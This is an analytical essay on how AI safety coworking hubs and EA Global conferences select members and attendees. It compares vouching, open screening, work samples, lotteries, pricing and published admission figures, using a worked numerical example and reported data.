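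Senior researchers' time is even scarcer than desks. Suppose ten of them each spare three hours a week for people outside their own teams. If 60 junior people share those 30 hours equally, each gets half an hour a week. With 180 junior people, each gets ten minutes, which is barely enough to explain a problem. In practice, senior researchers would choose whom to talk to and junior people would learn from each other, so growth would do less harm than this calculation implies. The shortage of senior time is still a good reason to limit numbers, but organisers need other criteria to decide who should get the places.

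### The argument over EA Global

The fullest public argument about selection and focus concerned EA Global, a conference series run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) that people must apply to attend. In *Open EA Global* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander proposed letting in anyone who wanted to come. The previous event had 1,500 attendees, compared with 10,000 at the American Psychiatric Association's conference and 13,000 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Alexander concluded that EA Global was small by choice.

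Alexander doubted that anyone could reliably pick out promising people. In 2020 Alexander and the journalist Kelsey Piper had given a talk to very ambitious students who wanted career-planning advice. By those students' standards, both speakers would have looked like the least promising people in the room when they were a similar age. Alexander was earning $20,000 a year teaching English for a Japanese company that soon went bankrupt, and Piper was on leave from college and babysitting in exchange for room and board.

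Selection could also shut out new ideas, because organisers who choose people that fit their current idea of a promising candidate will mostly get people who agree with them. The conversation Alexander remembered best from the 2017 event was with a working-class recovering alcoholic who campaigned against social pressure to drink. The man didn't convince Alexander that this was the best cause to work on, but he had impressive studies and changed how Alexander thought about social events.

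Some good people never applied. Alexander had stayed away to avoid taking a keen student's place and, after mentioning this to five people, learned that two had done the same. Alexander suggested opening the conference but restricting the app attendees use to arrange meetings, or holding smaller selective conferences on particular subjects.

Eli Nathan, who led EA Global at CEA, replied that the event existed mainly for one-to-one conversations, which attendees consistently rated as its most valuable part. He thought very new people would often gain more from learning the basics first. If the event were not selective, he said, the people everyone wanted to meet, who could offer jobs and mentoring, might be less eager to come. Organisers sometimes heard this complaint, but he said few people would make it publicly because it sounds elitist. Promising newer attendees would also have a worse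 time at a less selective event. The application process also let staff turn away people who had caused problems before. Newcomers could go to EAGx, a series of regional conferences with a lower bar for admission, which expected nearly 5,000 attendees that year.

Nathan also said that nobody took anyone else's place, because CEA admitted everyone above a fixed standard. Readers pointed out that CEA's acceptance emails asked people who couldn't come to give up their spot for another applicant. Nathan blamed old templates and corrected them. Someone with experience of hiring committees doubted that a fixed standard was possible in practice, because some candidates are always borderline and a committee that feels short of space will judge them more harshly.

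The two sides never agreed on whether extra people would get in the way. Alexander argued that an expert on plant-based meat at EA Global was already surrounded by AI researchers, epidemiologists and economists, and had to plan meetings carefully to find anyone relevant, so doubling the crowd might not change much. Nathan replied that many good conversations happen by chance, and that attendees might spend their time on less valuable ones. Alexander remained puzzled by the idea that important people would avoid an event because it was open. Another reader was also puzzled, and hoped this wasn't a case of C. S. Lewis's inner ring.

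After the conference's 2016 event, which had about 1,000 people, CEA heard that it was too big and that attendees got lost in the crowd. In 2022, attendees in San Francisco generally thought a larger event was fine. In a survey, 34 per cent wanted more people, 53 per cent the same number and 14 per cent fewer, though Nathan acknowledged that it covered only people who had got in. Since 2016, CEA had introduced a meeting app, better venues and more staff. The comparison offers a little evidence that some of the crowding problem came from how the event was organised rather than how many people it admitted.

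### What rejection costs

Alexander tried to estimate the harm. Suppose CEA rejected 1,000 people a year, 5 per cent left the movement in anger or discouragement, and another 5 per cent drifted away but would have stayed if they had attended a good conference. The movement would then lose 100 people a year. Alexander called these figures totally made up. If each share were 1 per cent, the loss would be 20. Either loss could be worth accepting if selection made the conference much more useful for everyone who attended.

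CEA found that rejection had a real but fairly small effect on whether people applied again or stayed involved. It worried more about people who never applied. One such person wrote in the same discussion that they had assumed for years that CEA wouldn't want them, even though they had a speaker's name badge from the 2018 event.

A doctor whose anonymous complaint had appeared in Alexander's post came forward later that month. The doctor had been involved in effective altruism since 2010, led a successful university campaign for cage-free eggs, and chosen medicine partly because the movement then recommended earning money to give away. CEA turned the doctor down three times between late 2021 and September 2022, while an undergraduate friend got into the London conference easily. The doctor argued that using repeat applications to measure discouragement would underestimate it, because people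 can resubmit saved answers while feeling worse each time.

For the third application, the doctor spent two hours on the form and mentioned having worked with Bankman-Fried, thinking that connections often matter. A well-connected friend also recommended the doctor to the admissions team, but heard that another rejection was likely. So a personal recommendation doesn't always sway a selective process. In September 2022 an applicant could reasonably expect a link to Bankman-Fried to inspire trust, but two months later it would have caused distrust.

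Outsiders can't tell whether CEA made a mistake. A staff member replied that they had explained the reason for the earlier rejections in a long call, which the doctor's post did not reflect, and had recommended EAGx. The doctor accepted that there was a specific reason but doubted it was the only one. CEA would not discuss the reason publicly, and the staff member worried that detailed feedback would help people game the system. Another reader objected that CEA could still reject anyone who followed the letter of its advice but not the spirit, and that secrecy made it less accountable.

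Alexander and CEA both worried that people would shape themselves to fit the admission criteria. Alexander thought this was a reason to be less selective, while CEA thought it was a reason to reveal less about the criteria. Vague criteria make an application form harder to game, but they also favour applicants who can ask a friend what the organisers really want.

### How an office differs from a conference

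Several of CEA's arguments are stronger for a hub than for a conference. An unhelpful conversation at a conference takes up half an hour that people had set aside for meeting strangers, but people go to an office to work, and a neighbour there can interrupt them every day. Space also limits hubs more, because a hub that fills its desks has to rent more space, while CEA was choosing venues with room for far more people than it expected.

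Admission mistakes also last longer at a hub than at a conference, where a disappointing guest leaves when the event ends. A new hub member may have moved house to join, so organisers will hesitate to send them away. Similarly, Pace found offices hard to experiment with because an organiser has mostly promised to provide a basic resource and then leave people alone.

The claim that sought-after people would stay away is also more plausible here, because a research group that finds a hub too noisy can rent its own office and would take its senior staff with it. No public evidence shows how many newcomers would drive such a group out. Constellation's weekly numbers roughly doubled in about a year by its own count, and it still describes its network as the strongest in the field. It evidently could grow without losing what it valued, though it chose the people it added.

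But exclusion from an office also does more harm than exclusion from a conference. Someone who misses a conference can try again next year or have similar conversations at a regional one, while someone who can't get a desk misses months in which senior people might have watched them work, and a public talk at the hub doesn't replace that. Nathan argued that EA Global existed to improve the world, not to make effective altruists happy. A hub's organisers could say the same, and they would be right that nobody is owed a desk. But the hub would still fail by its own standard if it turned away someone who would have done better research than the person it admitted.

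Protecting focus gives a hub good reasons to cap its numbers, to prefer people whose work is relevant to their neighbours, and to ask anyone who keeps interrupting others to stop. It gives very little reason to prefer people whom members already know, because an unknown researcher with a serious project takes up no more space and makes no more noise than a famous one. Preferring known people mainly saves staff time, because strangers take longer to check. Checking them is a serious problem for a conference with thousands of applicants, but a hub with about 40 members, such as FAR.Labs, has fewer places to fill. Even if 200 people applied in a year, spending an hour on each would take one employee about five weeks.

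## Other ways to admit people, and what they cost

A hub saves time by admitting people its members already know, but it misses good applicants whom no member has met.

Suppose a hub has 30 free places and 300 applicants, of whom 60 are strong, meaning they would do very good work there. Insiders know 40 of the applicants and can tell exactly which 20 of those are strong. If the hub relies on vouching alone, it admits those 20 and either leaves the other ten places empty or gives them to people the insiders don't consider strong.

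Suppose instead that staff spend half an hour on every application and ignore who knows whom. This takes 150 hours, or about a month of one employee's time. Half an hour allows only a crude check, so say it passes 70 per cent of the strong applicants and 10 per cent of the other 240. That leaves 42 strong candidates and 24 others. If the hub draws 30 of these 66 at random, it can expect to admit

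30 × 42 ÷ 66 ≈ 19 strong people

Insiders had never met two thirds of the strong applicants, so about 13 of the 19 would be new to them.

The two methods find almost the same number of strong people, even though the example assumes that insiders judge applicants better than the half-hour check does. If insiders judged no better, they would pick out only 14 of the 20 strong applicants they know. But the open screen also lets in about 11 weaker people, and a hub that cares a lot about focus might prefer to leave ten desks empty.

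If insiders know 30 or more of the strong applicants and still judge them perfectly, vouching admits more strong people, 30 to 19. It also does better if the hub has only ten places, because the insiders already know 20 strong people. Networks are therefore enough when members know enough strong applicants to fill the places and can judge them well. This was probably more common when the field was small, and it becomes less likely as hubs grow and more strangers apply. Even then, strong applicants whom nobody knows are not admitted, so the complaint about fairness remains.

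A hub can also combine methods. It could admit the 20 people its members vouch for and screen only the 260 strangers for the last ten places. Or it could screen everyone and then ask those who pass for a sample of their work.

| Method | Hours of review | Strong people admitted | Of these, unknown to insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching alone | Almost none | 20 | 0 |
| Screen everyone, then draw 30 | 150 | 19 | 13 |
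| Vouching for 20 places, screening strangers for ten | 130 | 26 | 6 |
| Screen everyone, check work samples, then draw 30 | 282 | 28 | 18 |

### Open applications with work samples

Work samples do so well in the table because staff spend two hours on each one, and because the example assumes they are as accurate as the first check but lead to mistakes about different people. If fluent writing fools staff both times, the gain will be smaller.

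Two hours is a realistic estimate of the time it takes to review a full application. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, surveyed people involved in a German grant scheme for higher education. Reviewers reported spending 1.9 hours on each full proposal, while applicants reported 39 hours of their own time and another 33 from collaborators. Careful selection therefore takes far more time from applicants than from reviewers, and most applicants get nothing for it. A hub can reduce this burden by asking for applicants' existing work.

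When staff have no time to assess strangers, they rely on people they trust. FAR.AI takes open applications for desks, but it also runs a separate grant programme with $12 million from Coefficient Giving. For now, the programme considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because FAR.AI has limited capacity to evaluate anyone else. The programme is meant for academics and independent researchers, but the four current grants on its website all went to people at universities. Even if all four were excellent choices, an independent researcher with no expert to nominate them can't compete, at least until FAR.AI opens the public calls it is planning.

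Some events let people produce a work sample during the event itself. LISA's *Saturday AI Safety Studio* is for people three to eight years into a career, with no technical background required. Small groups work with mentors from LISA's network on real problems from safety organisations, such as how to recruit staff, and each participant should leave with a finished project. Admission can be quick because the mentors see the work later. If LISA interviewed 60 people for the 15 places, its 15-minute calls would take 15 hours. The format suits people who can't leave a job, though they need to live near London and have Saturdays free.

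In July 2026 an organiser in San Francisco copied another LISA format, a one-day hackathon, and about 65 people produced 34 projects. The organiser's retrospective, *AI Safety Career Fair & Builders Summit SF*, likens a hackathon to a work trial. The comparison is partly right, but a team's project, like a co-authored paper, may not show who did what. Somebody also has to watch the teams work, and in San Francisco the organiser fell ill the day before and had to find a replacement facilitator.

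### Published criteria and reasons for refusal

Publishing criteria takes almost no effort once staff have agreed on them. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) publishes fairly detailed criteria for its EA Global conferences. It looks for applicants who understand the movement's main ideas and have plans that the event could help with, and it gives examples of answers that would fail. In one, the applicant writes only that they intend to start an AI safety organisation, with no details and no sign of relevant experience. Applicants may disagree with the movement's usual views if they explain why. A hub could explain "fit" in the same way, using a few real decisions with the names removed, although people in a field this small might recognise the cases.

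CEA's worry that applicants will tailor their answers is more serious for some criteria than for others. If a hub announces that it wants curious people, applicants will act curious. Applicants asked for a finished piece of research on a relevant problem can meet the requirement mainly by doing the research or by passing off somebody else's, and staff can check whose work it is.

Giving reasons for refusal takes more work. In the invented example, the hub turns down 270 people, and spending ten minutes on each would take 45 hours. Choosing from a short list of standard reasons would take perhaps a minute each, or four and a half hours. The 36 people who passed the screen but lost the draw would learn even from a standard reason that their work was good enough, and could sensibly apply again.

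Refusals based on someone's conduct are harder to explain. Staff may have promised a victim not to reveal a complaint, and if every other applicant gets a reason, an accused person who gets none can guess roughly what happened. A broad category such as "other reasons" would protect the person who complained if staff also used it for harmless cases. Some innocent applicants would have to guess why they were refused, but that seems acceptable.

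### Drawing lots among good applicants

No AI safety hub seems to choose members by lottery, but several science funders use one for part of their decisions. The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to do so, according to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020). *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) dates the council's lottery to 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation's to 2019. Usually, reviewers fund the best proposals, reject the weak ones and draw lots among those in between. A lottery makes sense when reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones but can't reliably rank the good ones, and it saves them from arguing over tiny differences.

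The Volkswagen Foundation tested how much a jury's final choice adds. From 2013 to about 2020 it ran a scheme for risky research ideas, awarding 183 grants from over 5,000 applications. Later in the scheme, a jury chose some projects, and a supervised lottery chose others from those the jury had rated good enough. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that both groups had very similar publications, patents and later careers, and that no applicants complained. The foundation was assessing its own scheme, and with so few projects it could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, a hub probably gains little from spending hours deciding between two good candidates.

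A lottery may also change who applies. Since 2022 the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small grants by lottery among the roughly 60 per cent of applicants who pass a quality check. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13 to 19 per cent of applicants and from 11 to 17 per cent of winners. Both shares rose by six points, so most of the change among winners came from more Asian researchers applying, and little from the draw improving their odds. Outsiders who expect a hub to favour its friends might likewise apply if they know the final choice is random.

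More applicants also mean more screening. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …*, compared the academy's partly randomised scheme with two of its fellowship programmes and found that the lottery attracted about 500 extra applicants a year. Screening that many for half an hour each would add 250 hours a year to a hub's work.

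One way to limit the work is to hold the lottery before the review. The German scheme that Luebber and colleagues studied received about 6,000 short outlines in 2024, drew 500 at random, and invited only those applicants to write full proposals. Reviewers then chose 152. Luebber and colleagues estimate that this took 68 per cent less staff and applicant time than reviewing full proposals from everyone who would have sent one.

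In the invented example, the hub could use the same method by drawing 136 of its 300 applicants at random, reading only their applications and admitting everyone who passed. On average it would still admit 30 people, 19 of them strong, with 68 hours of reading instead of 150. But nobody would read the other 164 applications, one of which might be outstanding. Half of the applicants to the German scheme preferred the lottery to ordinary review overall, but only 35 per cent preferred it on fairness. Women's share of grants rose from 38 to 47 per cent under the lottery, but the previous round had been first come, first served, so this doesn't show how a lottery compares with ordinary peer review.

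A simple threshold can also bring back some of the arbitrariness that a lottery is meant to remove. In the example, an applicant just below the pass mark has no chance, while one just above it has a 45 per cent chance. A reviewer who scores a friend slightly too kindly could lift them over the mark. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested existing lottery designs on real reviews from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss funder, and found that changing one review by one point could move an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

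They propose making the chance of selection rise steadily with the score:

*p* = *w* × *u* + *b*, with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1

Here *p* is the applicant's chance and *u* is their score, for example the average of their reviews on a scale from 0 to 1. The funder picks *w*, which sets how steeply the chance rises with the score, then adjusts *b* until everyone's chances add up to the number of places. Suppose there are two places and four applicants, who score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. With *w* = 2 and *b* = −0.6, their chances are 0, 20, 80 and 100 per cent. Raising one score slightly now changes the chances only slightly. A smaller *w* reduces the effect of favouritism further, but it also gives weaker applicants more places.

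A lottery would also show hubs what access is worth. Winners and losers would differ only by luck, so any large gap in their later careers would come from access. Researchers have already used New Zealand's lottery this way. The Health Economics Research Centre at Oxford reports that they followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years but could not tell whether funding increased later research output. One draw at a hub would involve even fewer people, so hubs would need several draws to learn much.

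A lottery is best suited to individual places, particularly temporary ones. A research group of ten can't plan around a 45 per cent chance of having an office. Before the draw, staff would still have to exclude people with a record of harming others.

### Charging for space

Lightcone let most people use the Lightcone Offices for free, but it charges for most things at Lighthaven. Oliver Habryka thinks charging made the incentives and social relations at Lighthaven much less strange and less sycophantic. This is plausible, because people who depend on a host's generosity have a reason to flatter the host, and paying customers can go elsewhere. Habryka now favours charging wherever possible, even if that prevents some worthwhile arrangements.

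Besides changing the price, Lightcone also chooses the few people with a permanent place at Lighthaven more carefully. Habryka describes Lighthaven as both more curated and less insular than the old offices, partly because it hosts big events for neighbouring communities. Any of these changes could have reduced the flattery.

Charging hasn't ended selection there either. When Lightcone Infrastructure opened Lighthaven for bookings, it quoted roughly $100 to $250 per person per day for retreats and conferences, and $25 to $75 per person for parties. It offered large discounts, sometimes waiving the whole price, to projects it thought were good for the world, and warned that it might charge more to clients whose alternatives were expensive. A staff member said they were happy to rent to people of any worldview, but that worldview mostly affected whom they subsidised. A group that Lightcone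 doesn't admire can therefore get in by paying, which it couldn't do at the old offices, but a group that can't afford the price still needs Lightcone's approval.

LISA has published simpler prices: £30 a day, £120 a week or £450 a month for a hot desk, plus £340 a month for weekday lunches and dinners. It may offer lower rates to people who couldn't otherwise afford to do "leading AI safety research". Publishing prices lets newcomers work out the cost in advance, though they still have to be admitted.

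Full-cost pricing would be hard on independent researchers. The Lightcone Offices cost around $10,000 a year for each person with access. At that rate, three months would cost $2,500, adding about a fifth to a quarter to what a self-funded newcomer spends on a stay in Berkeley. An organisation with a grant could easily afford it. Without discounts, a hub that let in anyone who paid would exclude people for being poor instead of for being unknown. If the hub offered discounts, somebody would have to decide who deserves them. Basing them on income would help, because income is easier to check than how promising someone is.

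### Guest days and partly open events

In October 2025, Mox began a guest programme that gives staff of partner organisations free visits. According to Mox's fundraising appeal, *Mox is the largest AI safety community space in San Francisco*, the programme soon had 144 participants from 19 organisations, compared with 183 full members. The partners include Redwood Research, GovAI and MATS, so most participants presumably already have colleagues and contacts in the field. The programme does little for someone between jobs, though Mox also invites people working on AI safety who are visiting from out of town to get in touch.

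Mox's coworking days are easier for strangers to use. For one of them, Mox asked people to register and then drop in whenever they liked. It scheduled office hours where newcomers could talk to Austin Chen of Manifund or Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours without an introduction. In London, LISA has hosted *How can I make AI go well?*, an evening of talks and speed networking. The event reversed the usual preference for people already in the network by giving priority to professionals who did not yet work in AI safety.

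Openness on this scale costs money. Mox held 377 events in a year, most of them free or cheap to attend. In early 2026 it was taking in about $100,000 a month and spending $130,000, a gap of about $160 per member. It had a few months of cash left and was trying to raise $450,000. Mox can admit an extra visitor at little expense because it has room for more than 300 desks, but at a full hub that visitor would take somebody else's seat.

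Mox may also have less to offer the people it admits. It noted in a planning document that, unlike Constellation, it doesn't have many AI safety organisations in its offices. It asked how far it should try to "climb the prestige ladder" with leading organisations and researchers, and whether this would conflict with building a warm, open community. Openness may have little to do with the difference, since many of those organisations were already in Berkeley. Mox is also selective about its private offices, where it wants to keep choosing tenants by fit instead of by who would pay the market rate.

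A career fair at Mox on 24 July 2026 was meant to give outsiders some of a hub's benefits in a single day. It was free, and 16 organisations took part, including Constellation, MATS and the Center for AI Safety. In the organiser's survey, 72 per cent reported some positive effect on their plans for working in AI safety. This included 56 per cent who had new leads or connections and 16 per cent who were pursuing something they hadn't considered before. Attendees discovered an average of about three organisations that they were excited about.

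These are good results for one day, but people who enjoyed an event are more likely to fill in its survey. If only half the attendees answered and the others gained nothing, the true figure would be 36 per cent. A survey that summer was also too early to show how many leads would become jobs. EA SF's *Welcome to July*, a newsletter that advertised the fair, cites an estimate by the career organisation Successif that finding a role in AI safety takes 6 to 16 months.

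Ten employers rated the fair 3.74 out of 5 on average, though two gave consistently lower scores. The organiser thought fairs were less useful to employers who were already well known or needed people with a lot of knowledge of the field. Employers could invite promising candidates to short interviews after the fair, but none did, because they wanted to assess people further through their own application systems. One piece of feedback was that there were too few jobs for the number of people at the fair.

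The fair relied on personal connections too. The organiser knew all the speakers and judges, had personally invited most of them, and found that organisations responded better to an email from Mox. Admission was also selective, and some people who did not get in could only join the happy hour afterwards. But the organisers' contacts also created an opening for people without contacts of their own. The organiser guessed that about 40 per cent of attendees came from outside effective altruism, including people from cybersecurity.

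An event like this doesn't have to take place in a hub city. A similar one was held in Zurich, where residents could attend for the price of a tram fare. According to *Learnings from the Zurich AI Safety Day*, 67 per cent of respondents counted one-to-one networking among the most valuable parts and 50 per cent chose the organisations' fair. Some of the organisations there found it more valuable than an EA Global conference.

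### Publishing admission figures

Admission figures are easy to publish and can correct false impressions. CEA accepted 84 per cent of applicants to EA Global in 2024, up from 76 per cent in 2022, while the number of applicants fell from about 6,000 to 3,500. It published these rates because it suspected that many suitable people thought the standard was very high and so did not apply. Several readers were surprised, and one decided to spend less time on the next application. Another thought that revealing such a high rate insulted people who had been rejected.

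A hub would probably have a much lower acceptance rate, and publishing it might discourage people from applying. Publishing the rate could still save time for applicants with little chance, especially if the hub also said how many places it expected to fill. The most useful figures for the dispute about gatekeeping would compare acceptance rates for applicants with and without a member's recommendation.

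Critics could easily mistake those figures for evidence of favouritism. In the invented example, the open screen ignores connections, yet it admits about 18 per cent of the applicants whom insiders know and only 9 per cent of the others. Known applicants pass more often because half of them are strong, compared with fewer than one in six of the others. To prevent this misreading, the hub would need to publish the figures for each stage. Everyone who passes the screen has the same 45 per cent chance in the draw, so if known applicants did much better than that over several rounds, the hub would need to explain why.
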